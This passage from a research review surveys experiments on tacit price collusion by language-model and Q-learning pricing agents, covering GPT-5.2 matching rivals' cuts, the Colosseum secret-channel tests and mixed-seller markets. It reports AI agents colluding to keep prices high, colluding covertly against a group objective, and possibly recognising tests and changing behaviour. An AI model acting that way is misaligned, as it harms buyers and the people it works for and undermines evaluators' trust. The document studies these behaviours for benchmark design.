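| Qwen3-8B, profit wording | 3.89 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.2, profit wording | 1.23 | 1.01 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.2, told that only the current round counts | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Qwen3-8B set by far the highest prices and showed no reaction. It earned less than it would have at the Nash price, so its high prices were simply bad pricing. The gpt-oss models stayed near the Nash price.

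GPT-5.2, by contrast, matched cuts in full, and both the matching and the high prices disappeared when future profits no longer counted. In one run that had settled at about 1.81, Tran and Yu changed only the sentence about the goal. The price history and the notes, which included the plan to match cuts, stayed the same, but the average response fell to 0.40, about what current profit alone would justify. This is the best evidence so far that a language model without special instructions can use something like a reward-punishment scheme.

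It did not reliably lead to collusive prices, though. Of the eight GPT-5.2 runs, two settled at price indices of 0.75 and 0.88. One settled far above the monopoly price, with profits well below the Nash level, and another had two very different prices. Two ended with low prices, and in the remaining two, prices were still falling when the run stopped after 100 rounds. The average profit was not significantly above the Nash profit.

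The losses from cutting are also not a reliable sign that the rival punished the cut. In follow-up tests of the two collusive runs, the seller forced to cut its price lost 0.28 and 0.41 of a round's Nash profit. The deviating seller lost about as much (0.29) in the run with the changed goal, where the rival did not punish, because its own later prices changed too. Courthoud found the same kind of self-punishment in Q-learning sellers. Tran and Yu therefore base their conclusion on the size of the rival's response.

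### The same profits with and without punishment

Tran and Yu also trained small language models inside the market, which most experiments with language models do not do. When a model trained against a copy of itself, prices fell to around the Nash level. Other copies trained against one of two scripted rivals, and Tran and Yu then paired each trained model with a copy of itself.

One rival always copied the model's last price. The model learned to keep its price high, since this rival would match any cut one round later. It never learned to respond to price cuts, because this rival never cut first. The other rival regularly undercut the monopoly price, and against it the model learned to match cuts.

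Both kinds of pair charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the Nash profit, so no index based on prices or profits could distinguish them. In the first kind, the rival did not respond to a forced 10 per cent price cut, and the cut was profitable. In the second, the rival matched the cut, which lost money in four of nine training runs. Cuts of up to 5 per cent were profitable even when the rival matched them, so the high price was not an equilibrium. A firm that trained its own pricing model could end up with either kind without knowing which.

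### What a benchmark has to fix or vary

A short list of numbers, such as the learning rate and the price grid, fully describes a Q-learning seller, but a language-model seller also depends on choices that economic theory treats as irrelevant.

Wording is the best-known example, but its effect differs between models. The two wordings that clearly separated GPT-4's prices produced similar price indices with gpt-oss-20b, 0.13 and 0.10. A benchmark therefore needs to test every model with several wordings, since one that is harmless with an older model may not be with a newer one. It should fix both the wordings and the list of markets in advance.

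The currency scale also matters. Multiplying all costs and prices by ten leaves the price index of every equilibrium unchanged. Yet Tran and Yu, using their own, shorter prompt, found that this change moved the index in six of seven set-ups with open models. For Qwen3-32B it fell from 0.96 to 0.25, and for Phi-4 from 0.85 to −0.09. These models presumably tended to choose certain numbers regardless of profit. Fish and colleagues used three currency scales in equal shares, which averages this effect out. Reporting each scale separately would be more useful, because a large difference between them suggests that the price does not come from strategy.

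A benchmark must also specify what the seller can see and how it answers. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market for identical products, where the cheaper seller gets every buyer and most standard learning algorithms end up near the competitive price. Language models that saw all past prices and named one price per round kept prices high against copies of themselves. Other models received a summary of past results every 25 rounds and replied with probabilities for a list of prices, from which a program drew the actual ones. Their prices moved towards the competitive level.

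The second design needs far fewer model calls, so a firm with many cheap products might well prefer it. The two designs differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show which difference matters. It does support Bichler and colleagues' conclusion that a regulator cannot judge a pricing agent from its model and prompt alone. The natural next step for a benchmark is to vary the history length, the notes and the answer format one at a time. Tran and Yu acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of GPT-5.2's matching depends on its note files.

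Studies need to give the exact version of each model and test each new version for competence. Tran and Yu fixed a rival's price at the monopoly level and checked whether the model found the most profitable reply, 1.66. The smaller gpt-oss model found it. Qwen3-32B earned only 68 per cent of the possible profit, and in many runs it copied its rival's price, which could easily be mistaken for cooperation in a two-seller market.

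Sampling settings are less visible but can change both the prices and the precision of a test. Fish and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, while Tran and Yu used 0.7 with their own prompt. In the forced-cut test, the two copies of a market should behave identically until the cut. When Tran and Yu ran open models themselves, two undisturbed copies gave the same answer in 94 to 98 per cent of calls. Models they reached through OpenAI's servers did so in only 23 to 45 per cent, so testing those models takes more repetitions. Limits on answer length also affect results. About 9 per cent of gpt-oss-20b's replies under the profit wording contained no readable price, mostly because the model reached the limit while reasoning, and the program then kept the old price. This overstates how stable the model's prices are, so a study should report how often it happens.

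Run length needs more thought than it usually gets. The GPT-5.2 sellers started with high prices and lowered them slowly, so the measured price can be higher in a run of 100 rounds than in one of 300. This may partly explain why Tran and Yu's average index for GPT-5.2 is 1.23, while the index calculated from Fish and colleagues' figures is 0.70. The shorter experiment had only eight runs, so chance could also explain the difference.

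### Models that may know the experiment

Language models, unlike Q-learning sellers, are trained on text, which may include research on algorithmic pricing. Fish and colleagues point out that the models may be influenced by public documents on antitrust, including their own paper. Their GPT-4 experiments predate its publication, but GPT-5.2 came out almost two years later and may well have been trained on it. In Tran and Yu's reruns, one GPT-5.2 seller described its aim as preserving a "focal equilibrium" at 1.81. The term comes from game theory, so the model's training evidently covered some of the theory, whether or not the model recognised the market.

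A model that recognises the experiment might price high, reproducing the published result, or price low because it treats the task as a possible test of its honesty. Many studies use the same market, so a model could recognise it from the familiar prices of 1.47 and 1.92. A benchmark could keep some markets private, with new demand parameters and a different product, and compare the results with those from the standard market. Evaluators could also ask the model to identify the experiment after each run, although its answer would not be fully reliable.

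### Stated reasons and behaviour

Reading a seller's notes takes much less work than copying its market and forcing price cuts, so it would be useful if the notes were enough. For GPT-5.2 they were fairly informative. Tran and Yu found that 46 per cent of its responses mentioned price wars or retaliation, compared with 2 per cent when only the current round counted. In one case it planned to "match the cut immediately next round (do not undercut)", and it did so.

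Other models wrote about price wars but did not start any. A version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before answering mentioned price wars or retaliation in about 15 per cent of its responses, but it responded to rivals' price cuts only as an ordinary competitor would. In a separate trading game where Qwen3-8B could send messages, it proposed acting together in about 80 per cent of the relevant messages, but it never made threats and did not respond when the other trader deviated.

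A benchmark that scored the text would wrongly count these models as collusive. It could also miss collusive models, because a model can copy its rival's price without writing the word "punish". Notes are still useful for deciding which price cuts to test. A model's assurances are also poor evidence of how it will behave. In an example from Fish and colleagues, GPT-4 said, when asked, that it would not lead a merchant to collude with other sellers.

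### Packaged tests for prices and auctions

EconEvals, a 2025 follow-up by Fish and colleagues, turns the pricing experiment into one of several standard tests of how language models behave in economic settings. It distinguishes benchmarks, which measure ability, from litmus tests, which measure a tendency. The collusion litmus test scores how strongly a model tends to charge supracompetitive prices. Claude and Gemini models also showed this tendency, to varying degrees.

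This is a sensible way to compare many models quickly. But a score based on high prices would rank Qwen3-8B, which prices badly and ignores its rival, well above GPT-5.2, which matches its rival's price cuts. To support a claim about collusive strategy, the score would need to be combined with a competence test and forced price cuts.

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tests language models as sellers in a double auction. In a double auction, such as a stock exchange, buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade takes place whenever a bid meets an asking price. The researchers varied the model, the pressure on it and whether the sellers could message each other. Sellers who could exchange messages colluded more. Only the runs without messages bear on tacit collusion.

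Those runs need a baseline for how language models trade without colluding, and the obvious choice, the competitive equilibrium, may be wrong. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) ran a double auction with 11 buyers and 11 sellers, all played by the same model. Each trader knew only its own limit price. The competitive equilibrium was six trades per round at a price of $2.00. The table gives averages over ten runs for the fifth and final round.

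| Traders | Trades | Average price | Price dispersion (%) | Share of possible gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7 | 0.91 |
| Competitive equilibrium | 6 | $2.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

None of these markets fully reached the equilibrium, and the smallest model came closest. Bad haggling is a simpler explanation than collusion. GPT-5.4 often improved its offers one cent at a time without closing the deal. The Gemini market had high prices and few trades, as it would if the sellers had formed a cartel. But GPT-5.4's market had even fewer trades at a price below $2.00, so the same reasoning would imply a cartel of buyers.

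Struski and colleagues note that collusion studies often treat high prices and small undercutting steps as evidence of collusion, but that these are hard to interpret if the models do not reliably find the competitive price even when they are not colluding. Comparing sellers who can exchange messages with otherwise identical sellers who cannot largely avoids this problem, because poor bargaining should affect both groups. However, this comparison measures the effect of communication, so a better control for tacit collusion would be sellers who are told that only the current trade counts.

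### Colosseum and the group objective

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looks for collusion among agents that are supposed to work together. Its tasks include assigning software tickets to agents and transferring patients between hospitals. Each task is a distributed constraint optimisation problem, in which every agent controls some of the decisions and a known formula $F$ gives the value of all the decisions to the group.

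Suppose some of the agents, a coalition $S$, pursue an aim of their own. Colosseum measures the damage as regret, the value that the group loses. The coalition is $\Delta$-collusive if

$$F(x^{*}) - F(\tilde{x}_S, \bar{x}_{-S}) \geq \Delta.$$

Here $x^{*}$ is the best set of decisions for the group, $\tilde{x}_S$ is what the coalition chose and $\bar{x}_{-S}$ is a baseline for everyone else's choices. If the best way for three agents to divide their tickets is worth 10 points, and two of them arrange to take only easy tickets, reducing the value to 7, the regret is 3. Agents may miss the best solution for reasons other than collusion, so in practice Nakamura and colleagues use the result of the same procedure without collusion as $x^{*}$.

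The agents discuss their plans before they act. To probe for collusion, the researchers give two of them a secret channel without suggesting any use for it. Another language model scores the messages for collusion, while the regret-based measures score the actions. Most of the 19 models showed some tendency to collude on the secret channel without being prompted to. Sometimes the agents planned to collude but then chose ordinary actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". The pricing experiments showed a similar gap between words and behaviour.

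Colosseum does not measure tacit collusion, because its agents can agree on a plan in words and so collude explicitly. The agents also decide only once, after the discussion. Without a later round, they cannot punish a deviation, so a reward-punishment scheme cannot arise.

The scoring would also give the wrong answer in a market. Suppose the group is the two bookshops from the first section and its objective is their joint profit. When both price high, they earn 8 together, the most they can, so their regret is zero. When they compete, they earn 4 together, so their regret is 4. The cartel would get a perfect score, while the competitors would look like the ones colluding. Including the buyers' benefit in the objective would make competition score better than the cartel, but the Nash price would usually still have positive regret because it is above cost.

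This group regret also differs from the regret in the test by Hartline and his co-authors, which is a single seller's lost profit. Nakamura and colleagues themselves contrast their cooperative tasks with the competitive markets in which researchers usually study collusion.

### Is there a shared suite?

As of October 2026, researchers do not appear to have adopted a shared test suite for tacit collusion. The closest to a standard is the logit market of Calvano and colleagues combined with the prompts of Fish and colleagues, which other researchers reuse but also modify. Tran and Yu shortened the runs from 300 rounds to between 100 and 150. Bichler and colleagues moved a similar seller to a market with identical products and measured prices on a scale from cost to the price ceiling, so zero on their index means cost rather than the Nash price. *Who Leads and Who Collects* differs in its number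 of sellers and length of run.

Scores from these studies cannot go into one ranking, even for the same model, mostly because researchers have not agreed on how to make them comparable. Much of the software already exists. Fish and colleagues print their full prompts, and Tran and Yu have released the code for their forced-cut tests.

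## Sellers that differ in algorithm, cost or patience

Most of the experiments so far put a seller in a market with copies of itself. Real competitors are rarely this similar, because they buy software from different vendors, have different costs and know different things about each other. Four studies from 2026 test whether high prices persist when sellers differ in these ways. Their conclusions seem to conflict, but much of the conflict comes from differences in the markets they use as a baseline.

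### How identical sellers can bias a test

In the 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, the sellers used the same algorithm and exploration schedule, so each seller's rival became predictable just as the seller itself stopped experimenting. Luo and colleagues describe shared settings as a form of coordination before the game begins, much as *Artificial Collusion* does. However, two firms could also end up with the same settings by buying the same product.

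Copies of a language model share even more. The four Gemini sellers in *Who Leads and Who Collects* all chose a price of 3.00 before seeing each other's prices, and in 4 of the 20 runs they stayed there. That price is so far above the monopoly price of 2.05 that each seller earned less than half of the Nash profit. Copies can therefore share mistakes as well as strategies, and the bias can go in either direction.

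A test with copies is still useful for a market in which every firm buys the same software. For other markets, a benchmark has to vary several things that are easy to confuse:

- Algorithm. A seller may not react to its rival's punishments in the way the rival's training partner did.
- Hyperparameters, the settings of an algorithm. One seller may still be experimenting when the other has settled.
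- Cost. Unequal costs change the Nash and monopoly prices, and also how much each seller gains from collusion.
- Patience. Only one of the sellers may care about future profits.
- Information. Only one of them may see its rival's prices.
- Horizon, here the number of rounds over which a firm judges its program. A program that pays off after three years may lose money in its first month.

### A game about choosing the program

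Luo and colleagues ask whether a firm would choose a collusive program if its rival could also choose. They call their framework a meta-game, since each move is the choice of a pricing program. It works as follows:

1. Train many policies. Pairs of Q-learning sellers learn in the logit market until their rules stop changing. The settings vary at random between pairs, but the two sellers in a pair share them.
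2. Sort the policies by two measures. Paired cooperativeness is the average discounted profit that a policy and its training partner earn together, over all starting states. Cooperative robustness is the same average when the policy faces a best response.
3. Give each policy an update rule, which is a learning rate of 0.5, 0.05 or 0.005 for the match.
4. Play the resulting strategies against each other. If the draw pairs a policy with itself or its training partner, the program draws again.
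5. Put the average profits in a table and solve for an equilibrium among the listed strategies. In a pure equilibrium each firm picks one strategy, and in a mixed one it picks at random with fixed probabilities.

The bookshops from the first section illustrate the sorting. In the table, both shops start at the high price and the rival is patient.

| Shop's rule | Daily profit with a copy of itself | Daily profit against a best response | Category |
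|---|---|---|---|
| Always price low | 2 | 2 | Less colluding |
| Always price high | 4 | 1 | Colluding |
| Copy the rival's last price | 4 | 4 | Robustly colluding |

The second shop cooperates well with a copy of itself, but a rival can undercut it every day. The third shop matches any price cut, so its rival does best by keeping its price high. With 15 prices, Luo and colleagues divide the trained population into thirds to set the boundaries. "Robustly colluding" policies are therefore only the best of this population, and rivals may still be able to exploit them.

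The main experiment has ten strategies. Nine combine the three categories with three learning rates, and the tenth starts with a random table. A match lasts 10,000 rounds, or about three and a half months at one round every 15 minutes. When both sellers have a cost of 1, they both choose a colluding policy with the fastest learning rate in a pure equilibrium, which has a profit index of about 0.70. A mixed equilibrium that also includes robustly colluding policies has an index of about 0.50.

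Both figures are running averages over 100 rounds, so they leave out most of the time the sellers spent adjusting to each other. The average profits in the payoff table, which appear to cover the whole match, imply only about 0.50 and 0.35. These lower figures matter to a firm choosing a program, because its profits during the adjustment count too.

Most of this collusion seems to come from learning during the match. When two robustly colluding sellers with the slowest learning rate meet, their average profits imply an index of only about 0.15. But sellers from the same training pair, or sellers that start with identical random tables, can exceed 0.80 with little or no adaptation. Luo and colleagues suggest that regulators could treat such instant success as a sign of earlier coordination.

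Sellers can collude even when their learning rates differ. In another test, with five rates from 0.3 to 0.7, a mixed equilibrium combined robustly colluding sellers with rates of 0.3 and 0.5, and the index was about 0.40. The length of the match matters more. If it lasts 3,000 rounds, about a month, sellers mostly choose robustly colluding policies that hardly change, and the whole-match index falls to about 0.2.

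These equilibria depend on the list of available strategies. Luo and colleagues also tested UCB sellers that remember the last round's prices, and these colluded more than the Q-learning sellers. But when they added a Q-learning seller with a random starting table to the list, firms chose it 48 per cent of the time in the new mixed equilibrium, although it had been a poor choice against other Q-learning sellers. Such an equilibrium therefore shows only that collusion can survive when firms choose among the listed programs.

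The framework also works with language models, although the evidence is more limited. In matches of 50 rounds with only four prices, GPT-5 mini sellers had two collusive pure equilibria. In both, the sellers had first received a history of play against a rule that is hard to exploit. Without this history, the model priced competitively unless the match began at collusive prices. However, the prompt gave the sellers the demand formula and mentioned price wars as a reason not to undercut every time, so it may have encouraged high prices.

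### Unequal costs

Suppose one seller in the logit market has a cost of 1 and the other a cost of 0.8. The equations from the section on market design then give each seller different reference points. The last row assumes any price cut leads to a permanent return to the Nash prices.

| | Cost of 1 | Cost of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash price | 1.42 | 1.35 |
| Nash profit | 0.175 | 0.303 |
| Price that maximises joint profit | 2.01 | 1.81 |
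| Profit at those prices | 0.237 | 0.527 |
| Lowest discount factor that deters a cut | 0.68 | 0.18 |

The low-cost seller gets most of the gain from full collusion, so the high-cost seller has more reason to cheat. At other prices the gain could be split more evenly, but the low-cost seller would then be more tempted to cheat. Sellers with unequal costs therefore have to coordinate on how to divide the profit as well as how high to set prices. Both discount factors are well below the usual 0.95, however, so collusion is still possible in theory here.

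Luo and colleagues conclude that collusion does not persist in this market. In equilibrium, the low-cost firm chooses only less colluding policies, while the high-cost firm chooses colluding or robustly colluding policies with the slowest learning rate.

The outcome is not fully competitive, though. The sellers earn about 0.19 and 0.36, above the Nash profits, which Luo and colleagues put at 0.17 and 0.31. This implies a profit index of about 0.3 over the whole match. The sellers may have colluded early and competed by the end, which would fit the conclusion.

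Another result makes it hard to attribute this to the unequal costs. When both sellers have a cost of 0.8, the same calculation gives an index of about 0.3 for the pure equilibrium and 0.2 for the mixed one. The published profits have only two decimals, so each index could be off by a few hundredths, but the market with unequal costs still does not look less collusive than a market in which both costs are low.

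Luo and colleagues attribute the effect of lower costs to a stronger temptation to undercut. The most profitable one-round cut from the monopoly price raises a seller's profit by 27 per cent when both costs are 0.8, compared with 22 per cent when both are 1. But this explanation is incomplete, because a return to the Nash price also reduces profit more when costs are lower, and the lowest discount factor that deters a cut is about 0.39 in both markets.

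Calvano and colleagues had found much more collusion between unequal sellers. Luo and colleagues report that the profit index in that study was 75.9 per cent even when one seller's cost was twice the other's. But those sellers used the same algorithm with the same settings and learned together in that market until they converged. The sellers in the meta-game faced opponents they had not trained with, played for 10,000 rounds, and used programs that suited each firm's own interests. Any of these differences could explain the gap. Testing pairs that had trained together at unequal costs in the same 10,000-round match would show how much of the gap comes from facing an unfamiliar opponent.

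### Four language models in one market

*Who Leads and Who Collects* mixes its four models (Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek) in markets with four sellers. It ran each of 11 compositions 20 times, for 200 rounds per run. Four compositions use a single model, six combine two models with two sellers each, and one has a seller from every model.

In the table, "baseline" means the average of the single-model markets for the models in the mix. The last column counts the runs with at most five price changes in the final 50 rounds.

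| Sellers | Profit index | Baseline index | Average price | Baseline price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | 0.72 | | 2.29 | | 19 |
| Claude only | 0.79 | | 1.91 | | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | | 1.51 | | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | | 2.62 | | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 2.10 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 1.90 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 1.71 | 16 |
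| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 2.46 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 2.27 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2.07 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 2.08 | 5 |

Single-model markets earned between 0 and 79 per cent of the monopoly profit. Mixed markets scored 0.31 on average and single-model markets 0.40, a difference that is not significant. The study concludes that mixing does not by itself reduce collusion. However, the spread between runs implies a 95 per cent interval for the difference (mixed minus single-model) from about −0.2 to just above zero, so the data are also compatible with a moderate reduction.

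However, the average price was below the baseline in all seven mixed markets, with an overall mean of 1.72 compared with 2.08. Most of this difference comes from markets with GPT sellers, which price above the monopoly level when they compete only with each other. In the three mixed markets without GPT, the mean was 1.82, compared with a baseline of 1.90. Buyers therefore paid less in mixed markets, but partly because the mix prevented this pricing error rather than collusion.

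The effect of mixing also depends on the models. Markets with Gemini had a higher profit index than their baseline in all three two-model combinations, although the result for Gemini and GPT reversed between the two days of data collection. The study traces the pattern to the first 30 rounds, when Gemini and Claude both start above the monopoly price and then lower their prices. Gemini changed its price in half of these rounds but in only 8 per cent of later ones, while Claude did so in 27 per cent and then 3 per cent. Prices mostly stay at the level they reach after this early decline, and that level is higher when Gemini is in the market. Claude starts lower, and DeepSeek pulls prices down further by responding to most early cuts with its own.

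The presence of GPT sellers mostly determined whether prices settled. Prices settled in 11 of the 100 runs with GPT sellers and in 102 of the 120 runs without them.

### Who earns the profit

The Gemini sellers kept the price high and earned the least of the three models that reached supracompetitive profits. In the markets with DeepSeek, Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79. This six-cent gap was enough to give DeepSeek a profit index of 0.87 versus 0.59 for Gemini. Claude also earned more than Gemini (0.95 versus 0.88), and DeepSeek earned more than Claude (0.39 versus 0.27). GPT earned less than every partner. In the market with all four models, Claude moved slightly ahead of DeepSeek, although the study describes the order as unchanged.

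The study compares this to price leadership, in which one firm supports a high price and others sell more by charging slightly less. After round 30, Gemini sellers followed only 22 per cent of new undercuts with a price cut of their own. Letting most undercuts pass does little to deter them, so these high prices may not count as collusion under Harrington's definition. Settling this would require forced price cuts, which the study did not use.

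A regulator therefore cannot assume that the most profitable firm is the one whose software raised the price. A benchmark should report each seller's price and profit, because the market's average profit alone does not show whether these are different firms.

### Unequal patience and unequal data

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, conclude that several common differences between sellers weaken collusion. They begin with a model in which both sellers use a grim trigger but may fail to notice a price cut. If the rival detects a cut with probability $\rho$, a seller keeps the high price only if its discount factor satisfies

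$$\delta \geq \frac{\pi^D - \pi^C}{\pi^D - \pi^C + \rho\,(\pi^C - \pi^N)},$$

where $\pi^D$ is the profit from undercutting, $\pi^C$ the collusive profit and $\pi^N$ the Nash profit. With the bookshop profits of 6, 4 and 2, this simplifies to $\delta \geq 1/(1+\rho)$. If the rival notices every cut, the threshold is 1/2, as before. If it notices half of them, the threshold rises to 2/3, and if it notices none, no amount of patience is enough. The condition must hold for both sellers, so one impatient seller or one that cannot see prices is enough to end the collusion.

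The experiments use the logit market and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The prompt gives each seller its discount factor, either 0.95 or 0. Each condition has ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. A run stops early if the sellers' prices stay within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds in a row.

| Two sellers | Average price | Above the Nash price | Price index |
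|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.801 | 22% | 0.73 |
| One patient, one with a discount factor of 0 | 1.619 | 10% | 0.32 |
| Both with a discount factor of 0 | 1.472 | 0% | 0.00 |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.576 | 7% | 0.23 |
| Models with 32 and 14 billion parameters | 1.775 | 21% | 0.67 |

The third row is a good control because it shows that this model prices competitively when it has no reason to care about the future. In the second row, the theory predicts lower prices than those observed, because threats cannot influence a seller with a discount factor of 0. The run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail suggests that prices stayed higher because the patient seller, like Gemini, supported them at its own expense. The patient seller charged about 1.65 and the impatient one about 1.60. The impatient seller earned within 1 per cent of the most it could have made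 against 1.65, while the patient one gave up about 5 per cent by not undercutting 1.60.

The difference in model size hardly lowered prices, but the sellers took more than twice as long to reach them. Keppo and colleagues report that the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

They also paired the language model with Q-learning sellers. Prices ended 2 per cent above the Nash price when the Q-learning seller was frozen and 8 per cent above when it kept learning. These pairs never met the stopping rule, and for such runs the study reports only the lower of the two final prices. The figures therefore understate the average price and are not comparable with the 22 per cent for two patient sellers.

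Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient sellers, but measured every price against the Nash price for two sellers. The last two columns below use the correct reference prices for each market.

| Sellers | Price | Reported increase over 1.47 | Correct Nash price | Increase over it | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.801 | 22% | 1.473 | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.000 | 36% | 1.370 | 46% | 1.00 |
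| 4 | 1.632 | 11% | 1.331 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.514 | 3% | 1.312 | 15% | 0.26 |

Five sellers still charged 15 per cent more than the competitive price, a figure that again uses only the lowest final price. The correction therefore weakens the claim that collusion breaks down with five sellers. Three sellers ended exactly at the monopoly price of 2.00. A language model might pick such a round number without any strategy, so this market needs to be rerun on another currency scale.

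### Pairs from different providers

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) replicates a 2024 experiment by Lin and co-authors in which two firms choose quantities of two goods. One firm makes the first good for 40 per unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. The price of each good is $100 - Q/2$, where $Q$ is the total quantity.

In the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of the good it produces at lower cost and 27 of the other. Both goods sell for 63.33, and each firm earns 1,444. If the firms divide the market and each makes only its lower-cost good, each sells 60 units at a price of 70 and earns 1,800.

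Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measure how far firms specialise and how concentrated each good's supply is, both relative to the Nash equilibrium. They combine the two measures into tiers from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). Dividing the market completely counts as tier 4, although it raises prices by only about 11 per cent. When nothing was done to counter collusion, the average tier was 3.1, and half of the 90 runs were severe.

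Those runs paired each of three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with itself and with the other two. According to the summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, pairs from different providers reached tiers broadly similar to those of same-model pairs.

The cost difference probably helps the firms coordinate here, because it gives both the same obvious way to divide the market, which any capable model can find on its own. Identical sellers in the logit market have no such guide to a particular high price, so a model's tendencies, such as its opening price, have more influence. Unequal costs can therefore make coordination easier in one market and harder in another.

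### Why the conclusions differ

Keppo and colleagues find that the price increase falls from 22 per cent when both sellers are patient to 10 per cent when their patience differs. *Who Leads and Who Collects* compares each mix with the average of its single-model markets. The equivalent baseline for patience is 11 per cent, the average of 22 per cent when both sellers are patient and 0 per cent when both are impatient. The mixed market's 10 per cent is very close to that baseline, so by this measure unequal patience has almost no effect of its own.

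Compared with the more collusive of the single-model markets, five of the seven mixes of language models have a clearly lower profit index, one is about equal, and only Gemini with Claude is higher. With this baseline, the four-model study would also support the view that collusion is fragile.

Each baseline suits a different question. A competition authority reviewing a merger that would make both sellers patient should compare the mixed market with the patient one. It should use the average if it wants to know whether diversity itself protects buyers, because replacing one patient seller with an impatient one changes both the mix and the overall level of patience.

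Keppo and colleagues provide only one of the baselines for unequal data. They did not run a market in which neither seller sees its rival's prices, so the fall from 22 to 7 per cent could come from the inequality or simply from less information. The comparison of model sizes has the same gap because it did not include a market with two of the smaller models.

The remaining disagreement is harder to resolve because the studies use different models, numbers of sellers and measures of collusion, and each uses only one basic prompt for its main comparisons.

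### Which pairings to run

A benchmark can support both comparisons if it runs three markets for every difference between two types of seller, A and B: two As, two Bs, and one of each. The effect of mixing on the profit index is then

$$M_{AB} = \bar{\Delta}_{AB} - \frac{\bar{\Delta}_{AA} + \bar{\Delta}_{BB}}{2}.$$

| Difference | Same on both sides | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Each algorithm with a separately trained copy | Every pair of algorithms |
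| Hyperparameters | Both fast learners; both slow learners | One of each |
| Cost | Both 1; both 0.8 | 1 and 0.8, with each algorithm in each role |
| Patience | Both 0.95; both 0 | 0.95 and 0 |
| Information | Both see rival prices; neither does | Only one does |

The benchmark can compare horizons without adding markets by reporting average profits after 3,000 rounds, after 10,000 rounds and at the end of the same run.

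Four algorithms make ten pairs, including those in which an algorithm is paired with a copy of itself. With unequal costs there are 16, because it matters which algorithm has the low cost. For algorithms that learn, the benchmark should run each pair twice, once with sellers that trained together and once with sellers that trained separately. Otherwise it would have the same problem as the two results on unequal costs, which differ in both the partner and the algorithm's settings.

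Detecting a mixing effect of 0.05 with 80 per cent power takes about 60 runs per market if the runs have a standard deviation of 0.11, as in the 2020 experiment. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, the standard deviation within a market is typically about 0.45, so with 20 runs per market the study could reliably detect only mixing effects of about 0.35 or larger. Detecting an effect of 0.1 would take about 240 runs per market.

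Once all pairs have run, their profits also provide the payoffs for a meta-game, which shows whether firms would choose the collusive programs at all. This requires testing every switch a single firm could make. That is harder in markets with four sellers, because four models allow 35 compositions. *Who Leads and Who Collects* ran 11 of them, but none with three sellers using one model and the fourth using another. Those markets are needed to test, for example, whether a firm in an all-Claude market gains by switching to DeepSeek. The 12 compositions of this kind should be run next.

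Computing time will limit which differences a benchmark can test with language models. A full 1,000-round run took Keppo and colleagues two to three days. A benchmark could test every difference with Q-learning sellers, which run much faster, and use the results to choose which ones to test with language models. But it should never drop one of the three markets for a difference to save time, because the result from the mixed market is hard to interpret without the other two.

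## Comparison with human players, and evidence from real markets

Every index so far compares prices or profits with their competitive levels. But people also keep prices high without any agreement, so a regulator may want to know whether pricing software keeps them higher than the managers it replaces would. If algorithms score 0.5 on the price index, the software has created a problem if people would have scored 0.1, but the problem already existed if people would also have scored 0.5.

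### People and algorithms in one market

*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) compares people and Q-learning sellers in the same market. Two or three sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to make, and each picks a whole-number price from 0 to 5. The 60 computerised buyers will pay up to 4 and all buy from the cheapest seller, splitting equally if there is a tie.

At the monopoly price of 4, two sellers each earn 120 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 3 earns 180 in that round. Werner uses 1 as the Nash price, but with two sellers 2 is also a Nash price, since each earns 60 there and would still earn 60 after cutting to 1. So a two-seller average of about 2 is not evidence of collusion.

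The simulations used the same range of learning rates as the 2020 experiment and a similar range of exploration speeds, with 1,000 runs for each of 10,000 settings. Taking the position of a firm choosing a program, Werner then scored each algorithm by multiplying its average profit over all states by the share of states in which its price was a best response. The results below for markets with only algorithms come from 1,000 runs with the settings of the highest-scoring algorithm.

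For the laboratory part, Werner recruited 313 participants through the University of Düsseldorf. They played online for money, could not communicate, and played with new people in each of three games. Each game had a 5 per cent chance of ending after every round, which gives future payoffs the same weight as a discount factor of 0.95. The games lasted 25, 17 and 11 rounds.

| Average price | People, game 1 | People, game 2 | People, game 3 | Algorithms |
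|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sellers | 2.14 | 2.75 | 2.84 | 3.97 |
| Three sellers | 1.57 | 1.95 | 2.40 | 2.26 |

With two sellers, algorithms charged significantly more than people in every game. In the last game, the price index was 0.99 for algorithms and 0.61 for people. With three sellers, algorithms charged more in the first two games, but the difference had disappeared by the third. Three algorithms still look fairly collusive when measured from the Nash price, with an index of 0.42, but they do no more harm than experienced people. However, the three-seller markets had only seven independent groups of people, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference.

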